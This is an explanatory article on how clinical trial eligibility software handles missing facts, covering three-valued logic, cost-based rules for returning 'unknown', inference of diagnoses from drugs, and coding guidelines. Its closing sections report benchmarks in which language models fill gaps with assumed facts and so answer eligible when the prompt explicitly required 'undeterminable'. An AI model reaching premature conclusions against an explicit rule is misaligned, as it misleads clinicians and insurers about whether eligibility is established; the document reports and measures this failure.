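Kleene's truth tables can return unknown when the answer is certain, as with "diabetes or no diabetes", and the same can happen with a realistic rule. Consider a trial that accepts patients without diabetes, and accepts patients with diabetes if it is well controlled. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, and the rule is:

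(not diabetes) or (diabetes and HbA1c below 8%)

Suppose that a patient's HbA1c is 6% and the record doesn't mention diabetes. The patient qualifies whether or not they have it. If they don't, they meet the first part of the rule, and if they do, an HbA1c of 6% meets the second. Under the tables, though, both parts are unknown, and so is the whole rule. This is because the tables evaluate each part separately and don't account for the fact that the patient's diabetes status must be the same in both.

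To avoid the error, software can evaluate the rule for every completion, meaning every way of filling in all the missing facts, and return unknown only if the answers differ. But each missing yes-or-no fact doubles the number of completions. Three missing facts allow 8, and 40, about the average in the Rennes cases, would allow more than a trillion. Programs called satisfiability solvers can often avoid listing them all. They search for one completion that makes the patient eligible and one that makes the patient ineligible, and the case is unknown only if both exist.

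For many rules, Kleene's tables give the same answer as checking every completion. This is true if each missing fact appears only once in the rule and no missing fact limits what another can be. The nine-patient trial is an example, because diabetes and metastasis each appear in one criterion. The answers can differ when a disease appears twice in a rule, or when criteria overlap, as "over 65" and "over 75" do.

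### When an unknown is worth its cost

Checking completions doesn't involve weighing them by how likely they are. A 1-in-200 chance that a patient has a dangerous condition leaves the case undetermined, just as an even chance does. Whether it is worth finding out depends on that chance and on the harm each kind of mistake would do.

Let p be the probability that the patient is eligible, given everything in the record. Let H_yes be the harm of a wrong yes, H_no the harm of a wrong no, and d the cost of the delay and work needed to find out. The average costs of the three outputs are:

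- yes: (1 − p) × H_yes
- no: p × H_no
- unknown: d

The best output is the one with the lowest cost. Unknown costs less than no when p is greater than d / H_no, and less than yes when p is less than 1 − d / H_yes. It is therefore the best output when:

d / H_no < p < 1 − d / H_yes

If d is large enough, the lower limit exceeds the upper one and unknown is never the best output. The formula also assumes that the follow-up always finds the right answer.

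The two harms are rarely equal. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with a suspicious patch in the lung. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain that a lung patch is cancer before starting chemotherapy.

The cancer drugs capecitabine and fluorouracil illustrate when returning unknown is justified. The enzyme DPD breaks down more than 80% of fluorouracil in the body. People with certain variants of the DPYD gene have little or none of the enzyme, and the drugs can kill them. In its *Safety labeling update for capecitabine and fluorouracil (5-FU)*, the FDA, the US drug regulator, advises doctors to test patients for these variants before treatment "unless immediate treatment is necessary".

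Strokes are different because waiting does harm. Drugs that dissolve the blood clot can limit the damage, but they raise the risk of bleeding. The American Heart Association's *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026) covers patients who are otherwise eligible for such a drug within 4.5 hours. Under this guideline, it is reasonable to treat them without waiting for blood-clotting tests if there is no reason to suspect an abnormal result. If nobody knows whether a patient has had tiny bleeds in the brain, the guideline recommends giving the drug without first doing an MRI scan to look for them.

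The numbers in the next table are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units. In both columns, 1 patient in 200 has an undocumented condition that makes the drug dangerous, so p is 99.5%, and a wrong yes causes 1,000 units of harm. Withholding the drug from someone who could safely take it causes 50 units of harm for the cancer patient and 100 for the stroke patient. Finding out whether the patient has the condition causes 1 unit of harm for the cancer patient, who can wait for a test, and 10 for the stroke patient, who can't.

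| | Cancer patient | Stroke patient |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of yes | 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 | 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 |
| Cost of no | 0.995 × 50 = 49.75 | 0.995 × 100 = 99.5 |
| Cost of unknown | 1 | 10 |
| Best output | unknown | yes |
| Unknown is best if p is between | 2% and 99.9% | 10% and 99% |

A 99.5% chance of being eligible is enough to treat the stroke patient but not the cancer patient. If the harm to the cancer patient from waiting were greater than 5, starting the drug without the test would be better. The FDA's exception for urgent treatment is based on the same reasoning.

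The stroke patient's eligibility is still logically undetermined. The guideline allows treatment without the test despite the risk, which amounts to applying the closed-world default to one criterion for a stated reason. Software can follow such a guideline and still show the doctor that nobody has done the test. The cost rule therefore supports the default whenever a wrong answer would do less harm on average than finding out.

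### Chow's reject option

The cost rule is a version of an idea that the engineer C. K. Chow developed for machines that read printed characters. If a character was too unclear, the machine could reject it, meaning leave it unclassified. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting characters and relates the error rate to the rejection rate.

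Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give the modern form of Chow's rule. Either kind of wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and a rejection has a penalty of c. With two possible answers, the best choice is yes if p is above 1 − c, no if p is below c, and rejection in between. If c is 0.2, for example, the machine answers yes above 80% and no below 20%. This is the cost rule with both harms set to 1 and d set to c. Rejection is only useful if c is below 0.5, because choosing the likelier of two answers has an average penalty of at most 0.5.

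*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) presents a rule that allows different penalties for false positives and false negatives, and treats a rejection, where the classifier gives no answer, as a call for a further test. Tortorella tried the rule on a small neural network that predicted diabetes from medical data, with seven combinations of penalties and benefits. Rejection was worthwhile only in the three with the highest error penalties. In the most extreme case, a missed diagnosis was penalized 32 times as heavily as a rejection, and a false alarm 16 times as heavily. The rule then left most cases undecided, sending 70% of the patients with diabetes and 57% of those without it for a further test.

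*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. Another drawback for eligibility decisions is that a rejection doesn't identify the missing fact or distinguish a gap in the record from a model's low confidence.

### Pauker and Kassirer's testing thresholds

Doctors have a version of this rule. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) divides the probability that a patient has a disease into three ranges. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the "testing" threshold, and treat without further testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold. The doctor should order the test, and base treatment on the result, only if the probability is between the two.

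The middle range corresponds to unknown, but Pauker and Kassirer don't assume that testing always gives the right answer. Their thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks, as well as the treatment's benefits and risks. An unreliable or risky test narrows the range in which testing is worthwhile.

Their approach also has a counterpart to determinability. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, give the example of an exercise test. An abnormal result would put the probability of disease at 98%, and a normal result at 76%. A doctor who would treat any patient with a probability above 50% would treat after either result, so the test is pointless.

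The original thresholds may lead to too little testing. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that they treat every test result as either positive or negative. Many tests return a number or a grade, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Ignoring this undervalues the test, so testing may be worthwhile over a wider range of disease probabilities than the standard formulas give.

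### If nobody follows up

All of this assumes that someone acts on the unknown. If nobody does, the patient goes without the drug or the trial place, just as if the software had returned no. Suppose that a share u of unknowns is never followed up. The average cost of an unknown is then:

d + u × p × H_no

For the cancer patient in the example, returning unknown has an expected loss of 1 if someone always follows it up. If one unknown in ten is forgotten, the expected loss rises to about 6, which is more than that of treating without the test. The two options are equal when about 8% of unknowns are forgotten. If every unknown is forgotten, the expected loss is 50.75, slightly worse than refusing the drug to everyone. Forgetting even a small share of unknowns can therefore cancel the benefit of returning them, though the sensible response would be to improve the follow-up rather than skip the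 test.

At Rennes, specialists already met every week to discuss each patient, so unknown cases went to people who could judge them. A program that screens thousands of records overnight may have no such meeting to review its unknown cases.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out when software that advises health professionals falls outside the rules for medical devices. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so the FDA recommends that the software show them missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review.

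## The case for inferring comorbidities the record implies

When software returns unknown, the record often contains a likely answer. A doctor who finds metformin in a patient's drug list will usually assume type 2 diabetes, and will be nearly certain if the patient's latest HbA1c is 9.2%. Software that returns unknown for diabetes in this patient ignores evidence that doctors use every day, and software that treats a missing diagnosis as "no" contradicts that evidence. Software can instead infer the comorbidity from the drugs, tests and procedures in the record.

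### Gaps in the problem list

Eligibility software often looks for diseases in the problem list, the coded list of a patient's conditions in an electronic record. In *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, Wright, Schreiber and colleagues (2023) cite their earlier figures for how complete these lists were in one health network.

| Disease | Patients with the disease who had it on their list |
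|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 78.5% |
| Diabetes | 61.9% |
| High blood pressure | 50.7% |
| Renal insufficiency or failure | 4.7% |

If a trial excludes people with failing kidneys and the software searches only this list, it would fail to exclude about 95 of every 100 patients it should. Yet doctors usually detect the condition with a blood test, and the result is in the same record.

The completeness of a problem list also depends on where the patient goes for care. Among patients whose laboratory results met the criteria for diabetes, 60.2% had the disease on their problem list at the worst of ten institutions and 99.4% at the best. Wright and colleagues observed and interviewed 63 clinicians, some of whom said they had stopped updating problem lists because the lists were so incomplete, which made them even less complete.

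### How strongly a record implies a disease

Some test results meet the definition of a disease. An eGFR below 60 for at least three months is enough for chronic kidney disease, so a patient whose readings have stayed around 50 for half a year has it, even if the record doesn't list the diagnosis. Software that infers it is applying the definition and can only be wrong if the readings are. The metformin patient has a single eGFR of 55, which might reflect a passing illness, so chronic kidney disease remains unknown until someone repeats the test.

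A drug is weaker evidence of a particular condition because it may have several uses. Insulin nearly always means diabetes, but metformin, another diabetes drug, also treats polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder, and some people take it to prevent diabetes. Beta blockers treat high blood pressure, angina, heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and migraine. SGLT2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys pass sugar into the urine, began as diabetes drugs, but doctors now also prescribe them for heart failure and chronic kidney disease.

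| Evidence in the record | Example | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Results that meet a definition | eGFR below 60 for three months | Chronic kidney disease, if the results are right |
| Drug with one main use | Insulin | Very probably diabetes |
| Drug with several uses | SGLT2 inhibitor | Diabetes, heart failure or chronic kidney disease |

A drug with several uses can still show that a patient is ineligible. If a trial excludes patients with diabetes, heart failure or chronic kidney disease, someone who takes an SGLT2 inhibitor for any of its usual purposes is ineligible, even if nobody can say which disease they have. Kleene's tables give "unknown" here. Checking every completion gives "ineligible", as long as the software discards the completion in which the patient has none of the three diseases.

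How much a drug implies also depends on how well doctors keep the record. If they almost always record diabetes, the lack of a diagnosis is itself evidence that the patient takes metformin for something else. The earlier formula for silence covers this, with the prevalence replaced by m, the share of the drug's users who have the disease:

P(disease | drug, silence) = m(1 − r) / [m(1 − r) + (1 − m)(1 − a)]

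As in the earlier example, suppose 90% of metformin users have diabetes and doctors record its absence in 30% of those who don't have it. The top and bottom rows of the next table use the completeness figures from the worst and best of the ten institutions.

| Diabetes recorded when present | Chance of diabetes, given metformin and no diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 60.2% | 84% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 99.4% | 7% |

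When no diagnosis is recorded, the same prescription is much better evidence of diabetes in a badly kept record than in a well-kept one, so a rule that works in one hospital can fail in another with more careful doctors. The calculation assumes that the software reads everything the doctors recorded. If it reads only the problem list, and some diagnoses appear only in letters, the relevant rate is how often diabetes is recorded on the list, which is lower than the rate for the whole record.

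### Checking inferred diagnoses against doctors' judgement

The most direct measurements of drug-based inference come from Quebec. *Assessing the accuracy of an inter-institutional automated patient-specific health problem list* (Poissant, Taylor and colleagues, 2010) followed 121 primary care doctors and 22,248 of their patients. A committee of doctors and pharmacists picked 241 drugs that each have one main use and linked them to 95 health problems. When a pharmacy dispensed one of these drugs, software showed the matching problem to the patient's doctor, who could confirm it, reject it or leave it for later.

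| Problem inferred from a drug | Confirmed | Rejected | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothyroidism (underactive thyroid) | 1,378 | 25 | 98% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 1,232 | 52 | 96% |
| Hyperlipidemia (high blood fats) | 1,862 | 404 | 82% |
| Iron deficiency anaemia | 313 | 116 | 73% |
| Open-angle glaucoma | 198 | 133 | 60% |

These drugs were the committee's best candidates, but doctors rejected two in five of the glaucoma inferences. Some rejected inferences may not have been wrong, since doctors could also reject a problem that had resolved, as iron deficiency often does.

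The high figures are uncertain too, because doctors assessed only about half of the problems the software inferred from drugs. They confirmed 39% of the total and rejected 9%, so the correct share could be anywhere from 39% to 91%. The figures also include patients whose diagnosis was already in the insurance claims, because the software counted a problem as inferred from the drug whenever both sources suggested it. Accuracy is probably lower for patients with no recorded diagnosis, who are the ones eligibility software has to make inferences about.

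The Quebec software also required doctors who prescribed through it to enter the reason for each prescription. Of the problems recorded this way, 96% counted as valid, partly because the software accepted the doctor's stated reason unless someone later removed it. Still, if every metformin prescription came with its reason, nobody would need to infer diabetes from it.

Loose rules do much worse. *The CARPEDIEM Algorithm* describes an attempt to identify heart failure from any one of several signs, such as a hospital stay or a drug treatment. The rules flagged 6.1% of the population, while family doctors had documented heart failure in 1.3%. If the doctors' figure were right, only about one in five flagged patients could have had the disease. Tighter rules flagged 2.3%. The doctors may have missed some cases, so part of the remaining difference could be real disease.

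The least favorable result comes from hospital coding. *Combining information from a clinical data warehouse and a pharmaceutical database* tested an algorithm that used prescriptions and laboratory results to suggest diagnoses missing from hospital bills. The algorithm suggested at least one for 68% of 4,312 stays. Two experts reviewed 285 stays and confirmed the suggestions in only 58, or 20%. In another 95, the record contained no information about the suggested disease. In the remaining 132, the record only implied the reason for the drug, so the experts could not add the diagnosis. If all 132 patients had the disease, the algorithm was right in 67% of the reviewed stays. Its measured accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether an implied disease counts as a diagnosis.

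### What medical coders may infer

Coders turn doctors' notes into the standard diagnosis codes on insurance claims. For US coders, a disease that the record only implies mostly does not count. CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), in force since 1 October 2026 and binding under federal law, base a diagnosis code on a statement by the patient's provider that the disease exists. The provider is the doctor or other practitioner legally accountable for the diagnosis. Their statement is sufficient, and the coder does not check it against clinical criteria.

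Coders can't infer a diagnosis even when a finding meets its definition. They can assign a body mass index code from a dietitian's note, but the diagnosis of obesity has to come from the provider, however high the index. For hospital inpatients, coders don't report an abnormal test result unless the provider indicates that it matters. If the provider has ordered more tests or prescribed a treatment because of the result, the coder may ask the provider whether to add it.

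Laboratory values often have no matching code. In *Combining information from a clinical data warehouse and a pharmaceutical database*, 1,270 stays had a potassium result, and 152 of those had a result above 5 mmol/L but no code for hyperkalemia (high potassium). An algorithm could add the code from the number alone. But a damaged blood sample can also give a high reading, and a coder who has never seen the patient would have difficulty telling the difference.

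When the guidelines address drugs, they start from a disease that the provider has already documented. If a record documents diabetes without its type, the coder assigns type 2, even if the patient uses insulin. If a record documents that a patient is HIV-positive and takes antiretroviral drugs, the coder records infection without symptoms unless the record also documents HIV-related illness. People who take medication to prevent HIV have a separate code. Some drugs are used for both treatment and prevention, so software that inferred HIV from the drug alone would assign the diagnosis to people who take it for prevention.

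The guidelines base their rule on the provider's legal accountability and the need for complete documentation, and they limit coders to what is known at each visit. Another reason for caution is that hospitals can earn more for patients with serious additional diseases, so letting them bill for inferred diseases would reward them for inferring too much.

Coders may make some inferences about diseases already documented. When the classification uses the word "with" to link two conditions, coders presume that one caused the other unless the record shows otherwise.

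The guidelines govern what coders report, so a doctor or a screening program can still suspect diabetes. But an eligibility rule that checks only diagnosis codes will miss conditions the coders did not report. For example, a patient who weighs 150 kilograms may have no obesity code.

The guidelines also distinguish two kinds of "unknown". For most inpatient diagnoses, hospitals must report whether the patient already had the disease on admission, and the options include yes, no, U (the documentation is insufficient) and W (the provider cannot determine the answer clinically). Coders should rarely use U and are encouraged to ask the provider instead. An eligibility system could use the same distinction to avoid asking doctors questions they have already tried to answer.

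### Tu's five grades and Bayesian networks

Designers of trial software have long tried to record that a disease is likely without declaring it present. Köpcke and Prokosch (2014), in *Employing Computers for the Recruitment into Clinical Trials*, reviewed 79 such systems and describe two methods by Tu and colleagues. One gives each criterion one of five grades:

- the patient meets the criterion;
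- the patient probably meets it;
- no assertion is possible;
- the patient probably fails it;
- the patient fails it.

Each criterion has rules that assign a grade from the patient's data or supply a default. The patient on metformin could get "probably meets" for diabetes and "meets" for eGFR. For the criterion of no past pancreatitis, the designer could choose "no assertion possible", or "probably meets" if they trust doctors to record pancreatitis.

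The grades distinguish an inferred disease from a documented one, which plain three-valued logic cannot do, but they are harder to combine. If a designer extended Kleene's rule and gave each patient the lowest grade they received on any criterion, a patient who probably met each of ten criteria would be graded as probably eligible. However, if "probably" means 90% and the criteria are independent, the patient has only a 35% chance of meeting all ten.

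Tu's other method, a Bayesian network, keeps track of such chances. It represents each fact as a node and links facts that depend on each other, such as diabetes and metformin. The probabilities come from experts or old patient data. A recorded fact gets a probability of 1 or 0, a missing fact keeps its default probability, and the network calculates the chance that the patient is eligible. In the clinic with the least complete lists, the metformin patient has an 84% chance of diabetes. If the chance of past pancreatitis is 0.5%, as in the earlier example, and the two are independent, the patient's chance of eligibility is a little over 83%.

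The drawback was that someone had to build a network by hand for every trial. Two later groups used the approach, but another argued that the design effort, computing time and difficulty of scaling up discouraged its use. Köpcke and Prokosch also doubt that complex reasoning recruits more patients than simple database queries. A figure such as "83%" is also hard to use in practice, because a nurse can't tell from it what to ask.

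Machine learning removes some of the manual work. ConcertAI's *Digital trial solutions eScreening software to rank patients* describes a commercial system that trains a separate model for each criterion. When a patient's information for a criterion is missing, the model predicts the probability that the patient would meet it. The company evaluated the system on a trial with 49 criteria and 10,156 patients with the relevant cancer. Each model has to learn from patients whose information is present, who may differ from the rest because doctors tend to order a test when they already suspect something.

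### Language models as a source of clues

Experts take a long time to build a list of clues, but a language model can draft one in minutes. Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms*, tried this with Gemini-2.5-Flash, which newer models have since surpassed. They inferred measurements from diagnoses, the reverse of inferring diabetes from a test result. Their score of bodily wear and tear used ten measurements, such as blood pressure and HbA1c. If a measurement was missing, they counted it as unhealthy when the patient had a related diagnosis, such as diabetes for HbA1c, and otherwise left it missing.

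Clinicians first wrote a list of 20 search terms for such diagnoses. Gemini then proposed longer lists, once from the names of the measurements alone and once with the clinicians' terms as examples. The team compared the lists on 100 patients, who were missing 413 of their 1,000 values.

| Method | Missing values filled |
|---|---|
| Expert reviewers reading the charts | 45 |
| Software with the clinicians' 20 terms | 51 |
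| Software with Gemini's 656 terms, no examples given | 3 |
| Software with Gemini's 950 terms, examples given | 55 |
| The same list after clinicians removed bad matches | 45 |

Without examples, Gemini's list was nearly useless, although it was more than 30 times as long as the clinicians'. With examples, it filled the most gaps, though not always correctly. Two clinicians reviewed the 275 diagnosis codes that this list matched in the study's patients, and 243 were accepted by at least one of them. The rejected codes included pulmonary hypertension, which affects the blood vessels of the lungs and is weak evidence about ordinary blood pressure. Others came from the clinicians' own terms, such as "diabetes", which also matched diabetes insipidus, an unrelated disorder of the body's water balance.

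Even the reviewed list filled only 11% of the gaps. The benchmark was also expert judgement, because nobody could go back and take the missing measurements. The experiment supports having the model propose general links, clinicians approve them and ordinary software apply them to each patient.

Other systems let the model infer diagnoses directly for each patient. SatIR does this when a note describes symptoms without naming a disease. In *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research*, Wang, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) describe a related system that predicts future diagnoses. They combined GPT-5 with a model trained on patient records and with medical searches, and asked for the 20 diagnosis codes most likely to appear at a patient's next hospital admission. About 25% of the predictions were correct, and they included 35% of the codes that doctors later recorded in one dataset and 48%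 in another. Predicting future diagnoses is harder than inferring ones missing from the record, because the patient may not have the disease yet, so these figures don't show how accurately a model would infer missing diagnoses.

The system's design is more useful here than its score. For each suggestion, Wang and colleagues separate the clue in the patient's record from the medical evidence that links it to a disease and from the exact meaning of the code. For the metformin patient, the clue is the prescription and the link is that metformin treats type 2 diabetes. The code's exact meaning matters because a patient with another type of diabetes would not meet the drug's criterion, which requires type 2. This separation lets a doctor who disagrees with the inference see where it goes wrong.

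### Three outputs for the metformin patient

When software finds metformin in a record but no diabetes diagnosis, it can report diabetes as true, as unknown, or as unknown with a note that the metformin suggests diabetes and someone should confirm it. The consequences depend on whether the eligibility rule requires diabetes or excludes people who have it. The rule for the drug in the running example requires it. A contrasting example is a hypothetical trial that excludes people with diabetes because the drug being tested raises blood sugar.

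| Output for diabetes | Drug that requires diabetes | Trial that excludes diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| True | A patient who takes metformin for another reason may get a drug for a disease they don't have | The same patient loses a place in the trial |
| Unknown | Someone has to ask, and may not notice the metformin | Someone has to ask, and may assume that silence means "no" |
| Unknown, with the clue | Someone asks why the patient takes metformin | Someone asks why the patient takes metformin before enrolling them |

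Inferring that a patient has a disease is lenient when the trial requires the disease and cautious when the trial excludes it. Treating an unrecorded disease as absent has the opposite effect. The same evidence can therefore justify different outputs in the two cases. Suppose that asking causes 1 unit of harm, wrongly excluding a patient from the trial causes 10, and giving the diabetes drug to someone without diabetes causes 100. These harm values are invented, but the Quebec doctors did confirm 96% of the type 2 diabetes inferences.

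| | Drug that requires diabetes | Trial that excludes diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm of inferring diabetes at 96% | 0.04 × 100 = 4 | 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 |
| Harm of asking | 1 | 1 |
| Better choice | Ask | Infer |
| Inferring is better above | 99% | 90% |

Asking would be better in both cases at 84%, the figure for the clinic with the least complete lists. It is better still in the running example, because somebody has to ask the patient about pancreatitis anyway and a second question takes only a moment.

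Attaching the clue also helps catch medication errors that inference can hide. *The Association Between Comorbidities and Prescribed Drugs* used links between drugs and diseases to fill gaps in the records of patients with suspected sleep apnea, but it warns that a mismatch in the record can indicate a medication error. If someone added metformin to the wrong patient's list, software that infers diabetes would make the record look consistent. Asking why the patient takes it would probably uncover the error.

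Wright and colleagues tested this kind of output at four health systems. Their software looked for signs of 12 heart, lung and blood conditions that were missing from patients' problem lists. One such sign was a raised blood marker that suggests heart failure. They randomly assigned clinicians to see the suggestions or work without them. At the Boston site, for example, clinicians who saw a suggestion could add the condition or reply that the patient didn't have it.

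Clinicians who saw the suggestions added the missing problem in 22.1% of 288,832 cases, against 2.3% of similar cases in the control group. The rate ranged from 9% for past heart attacks to 33% for hyperlipidemia. This agrees with a smaller trial of the same idea, *Improving completeness of electronic problem lists through clinical decision support* (Wright, Pang and colleagues, 2012). In that trial, alerts accounted for 70.4% of the study problems that clinicians in the intervention group recorded.

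The acceptance rate doesn't measure the rules' accuracy. The team designed them to raise few false alarms, and suspects that many clinicians didn't read the alerts or didn't think updating the list was their job. Clues need to be reviewed by someone with the time and a reason to respond. In a separate project, the team paid junior doctors $1.45 per chart to check whether patients had lost their spleen, and this worked at least twice as well as an alert.

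Better lists did not visibly improve care either. At the one site that measured it, patients in the two groups did equally well on standard quality measures such as blood pressure control. This result doesn't count against using clues in eligibility decisions, where a missing diagnosis can change the answer directly, but the trial did not measure whether they improved those decisions.

### Evidence and policy

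A hospital should measure in its own records how many metformin users have diabetes, how often doctors record it and how often they confirm it when it is suggested, because these figures vary so much between institutions. The data cannot settle whether a disease that no clinician has named should count at all, or how much certainty is enough, which depends on whose harm counts for more.

The US coding guidelines have explicit rules for uncertain information. If a doctor writes "probable" pneumonia when a patient leaves hospital, the coder records pneumonia, but after an office visit the coder must record only the symptoms or findings. Coders may record HIV only if it is confirmed, even in hospital. If it isn't clear whether a hurricane caused an injury, they assume that it did. Because the same evidence can be coded differently under these rules, a trial sponsor or insurer that wants software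 to infer diabetes from metformin use has to write that into the rule.

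## Do models answer unknown when the rule requires it?

An insurer or trial sponsor can write a rule that keeps undocumented facts unknown, but this only helps if the software follows it. Ordinary code returns "unknown" whenever it is programmed to. A language model may instead assume a value for the missing fact and base its decision on that value, an error known as gap-filling. The result is a premature conclusion, which is a yes or no when the documented facts don't settle the case.

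The opposite mistake is unnecessary abstention, which means answering "unknown" when the case is determinable. A good test has to include both determinable and indeterminable cases, because a model that always answered "unknown" would never reach a premature conclusion but would be useless. Two benchmarks from 2026 include both, one with risk scores and the other with insurance rules for cancer drugs.

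### ClinDet-Bench

For ClinDet-Bench, Watanabe and colleagues wrote 188 short patient descriptions covering 16 clinical scores. Each question asks whether the patient meets a criterion, such as "high risk" on CHADS2, and the model chooses between "Met", "Not met" and "Unable to determine". In 64 descriptions, every item of the score is given. Another 60 leave items out, but the answer can still be determined. In the other 64, it can't be determined because the missing items could change it.

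A model could also fail because it is unfamiliar with a score. The team asked each model to explain all 16 scores, had a physician check the explanations, and counted only the scores that the model explained correctly. o3-pro explained all 16 correctly, and Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest, explained 11. The table gives the share of correct answers when the prompt asked only for a final judgement.

| Model | Complete | Incomplete but determinable | Undeterminable |
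|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 90% | 9% |
| o3-pro | 100% | 97% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 98% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 95% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 83% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 91% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 74% | 52% |

Across this prompt and two others, the models answered 95% to 100% of the complete cases correctly, 71% to 98% of the determinable ones and 9% to 75% of the undeterminable ones. GPT-5.2 did worst, answering "Unable to determine" in only 5 of its 56 undeterminable cases with the plain prompt.

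The models did worse on scores with more items. When prompted to think step by step, they recognised 59% of undeterminable cases for scores with up to five items, but only 32% for longer scores.

A physician on the team sorted the models' errors under the step-by-step prompt. Of 245 errors, 186 (76%) were gap-filling. In another 41, the model treated the missing information as decisive and either abstained or chose the more severe category as a precaution. The remaining 18 included mistakes in adding up the score or comparing it with the threshold. The paper's accuracy figures imply 275 errors under this prompt, so the count seems to leave out 30. Even if none of those 30 were gap-filling, gap-filling would still account for about two thirds of the total.

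Gemini 3 Pro made a typical gap-filling error with a patient who had acute pancreatitis. The Glasgow-Imrie score has eight items, and 3 points mean severe disease. This patient scored no points on the four items in the description. The other four, all blood tests, were missing, so the score could be anything from 0 to 4. The model wrote that at least three of the missing tests would have to be abnormal to reach 3 points, cited the reassuring results it had, and answered "Not met".

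GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with a newborn. The Apgar score rates a baby's condition, and a score of 7 or more is normal. This baby already had 7 points, and the one missing item, muscle tone, could only raise the score. GPT-5.2 still answered "Unable to determine" because that item was missing.

A hospital can usually run the four missing tests before it decides. A doctor who had to decide at once might reasonably argue as Gemini did, since three abnormal results out of four may well be unlikely in such a patient.

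The prompts also did not specify how to treat facts missing from the description. A model that assumes a missing fact is false is following the closed-world default, as MedCalc-Bench does, and many doctors would read a short history the same way. Some of the errors may therefore reflect only a different default from the benchmark's. The team reasoned that doctors would score 100% because the answers follow from arithmetic, but did not test any doctors.

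### Is there a trade-off?

A model that answers "Unable to determine" more often will recognise more undeterminable cases but also abstain on more determinable ones. Under the plain prompt, GPT-4o recognised 58% of undeterminable cases, compared with 9% for GPT-5.2, but it answered only 71% of determinable cases correctly, compared with 90% for GPT-5.2. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that this trade-off is inevitable.

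Their data support a weaker claim. Across the 24 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between accuracy on the two kinds of case was −0.35, which could be due to chance (p = 0.097). Watanabe and colleagues had found a stronger correlation of −0.45 (p = 0.027) in an earlier version of the benchmark with half as many cases. Models also differ in how well they tell the two kinds of case apart. Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-4o on both, which it could not have achieved just by abstaining more or less often.

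### Korean insurance rules for cancer drugs

In *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) tested models on a task closer to a real eligibility decision. South Korea's national health insurance pays for a cancer drug only if the patient meets published conditions, and a government agency reviews the claims after treatment. The researchers took 74 drug regimens for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer from the February 2026 guidelines and invented three patients for each: one eligible, one ineligible and one whose eligibility could not be determined.

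For example, in the cases for the drug topotecan, used alone for cervical cancer, the eligible patient has recurrent cancer and is on a second line of treatment. The ineligible patient has recurrent cancer but is on a first line. The undeterminable patient has recurrent cancer, but the case doesn't state the line of treatment. In every ineligible or undeterminable case, only one or two conditions are failed or missing. Three gynaecological cancer specialists checked the cases. A nurse who reviews insurance claims then agreed with them on 211 of the 222, and they settled the rest together.

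The prompt defined all three outputs, unlike the one in ClinDet-Bench. Models had to answer "undeterminable" if no condition was violated but at least one could not be assessed because information was absent, so a model that assumed a missing fact broke an explicit instruction. Each model also received the official guideline as a PDF. The model judged every case three times, and the majority answer counted.

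The six models recognised 93.2% to 98.6% of eligible patients and 86.5% to 97.3% of ineligible ones. They did much worse on the 74 patients whose eligibility could not be determined.

| Model | Called undeterminable (correct) | Called eligible | Called ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 (70.3%) | 21 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 (56.8%) | 31 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41 (55.4%) | 33 | 0 |
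| GPT-5 Mini | 41 (55.4%) | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 (52.7%) | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 (44.6%) | 37 | 4 |

The models made 235 errors. Of these, 196 (83%) were gap-filling, 20 came from misapplying a condition, and 19 were unnecessary abstentions. The abstentions occurred mostly when information about one condition was missing and another condition had clearly failed. The correct answer in such cases is false, because Kleene's rule makes "false and unknown" false, and the prompt stated that rule in words.

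In 188 of the 196 gap-filling errors, the model called the patient eligible. The closed-world default would have called these patients ineligible, because it counts an unmentioned line of treatment as a requirement not met. In ClinDet-Bench, by contrast, models mostly filled gaps by treating an unmentioned finding as absent. Most likely, models in both cases assume whatever is usual in the context. Most people without a recorded stroke haven't had one, and most patients whose doctor requests a second-line drug are probably on their second line. If so, gap-filling can be too strict or too lenient depending on the rule, just as the closed-world default can.

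In Korea, the lenient error can cost the hospital money. If the agency later finds that a patient was ineligible, it can refuse to pay any of the drug cost, which Seo and colleagues put at about $2,200 to $4,400 per treatment cycle. Asking a model costs at most about 10 cents per case.

### Complex rules and missed conditions

The models' success on undeterminable patients varied widely by cancer.

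| Cancer | Regimens | Conditions per regimen, mean (range) | Undeterminable patients recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical | 15 | 2.9 (2–6) | 78.9% |
| Ovarian | 42 | 4.5 (2–8) | 63.5% |
| Uterine | 17 | 4.5 (3–11) | 16.7% |

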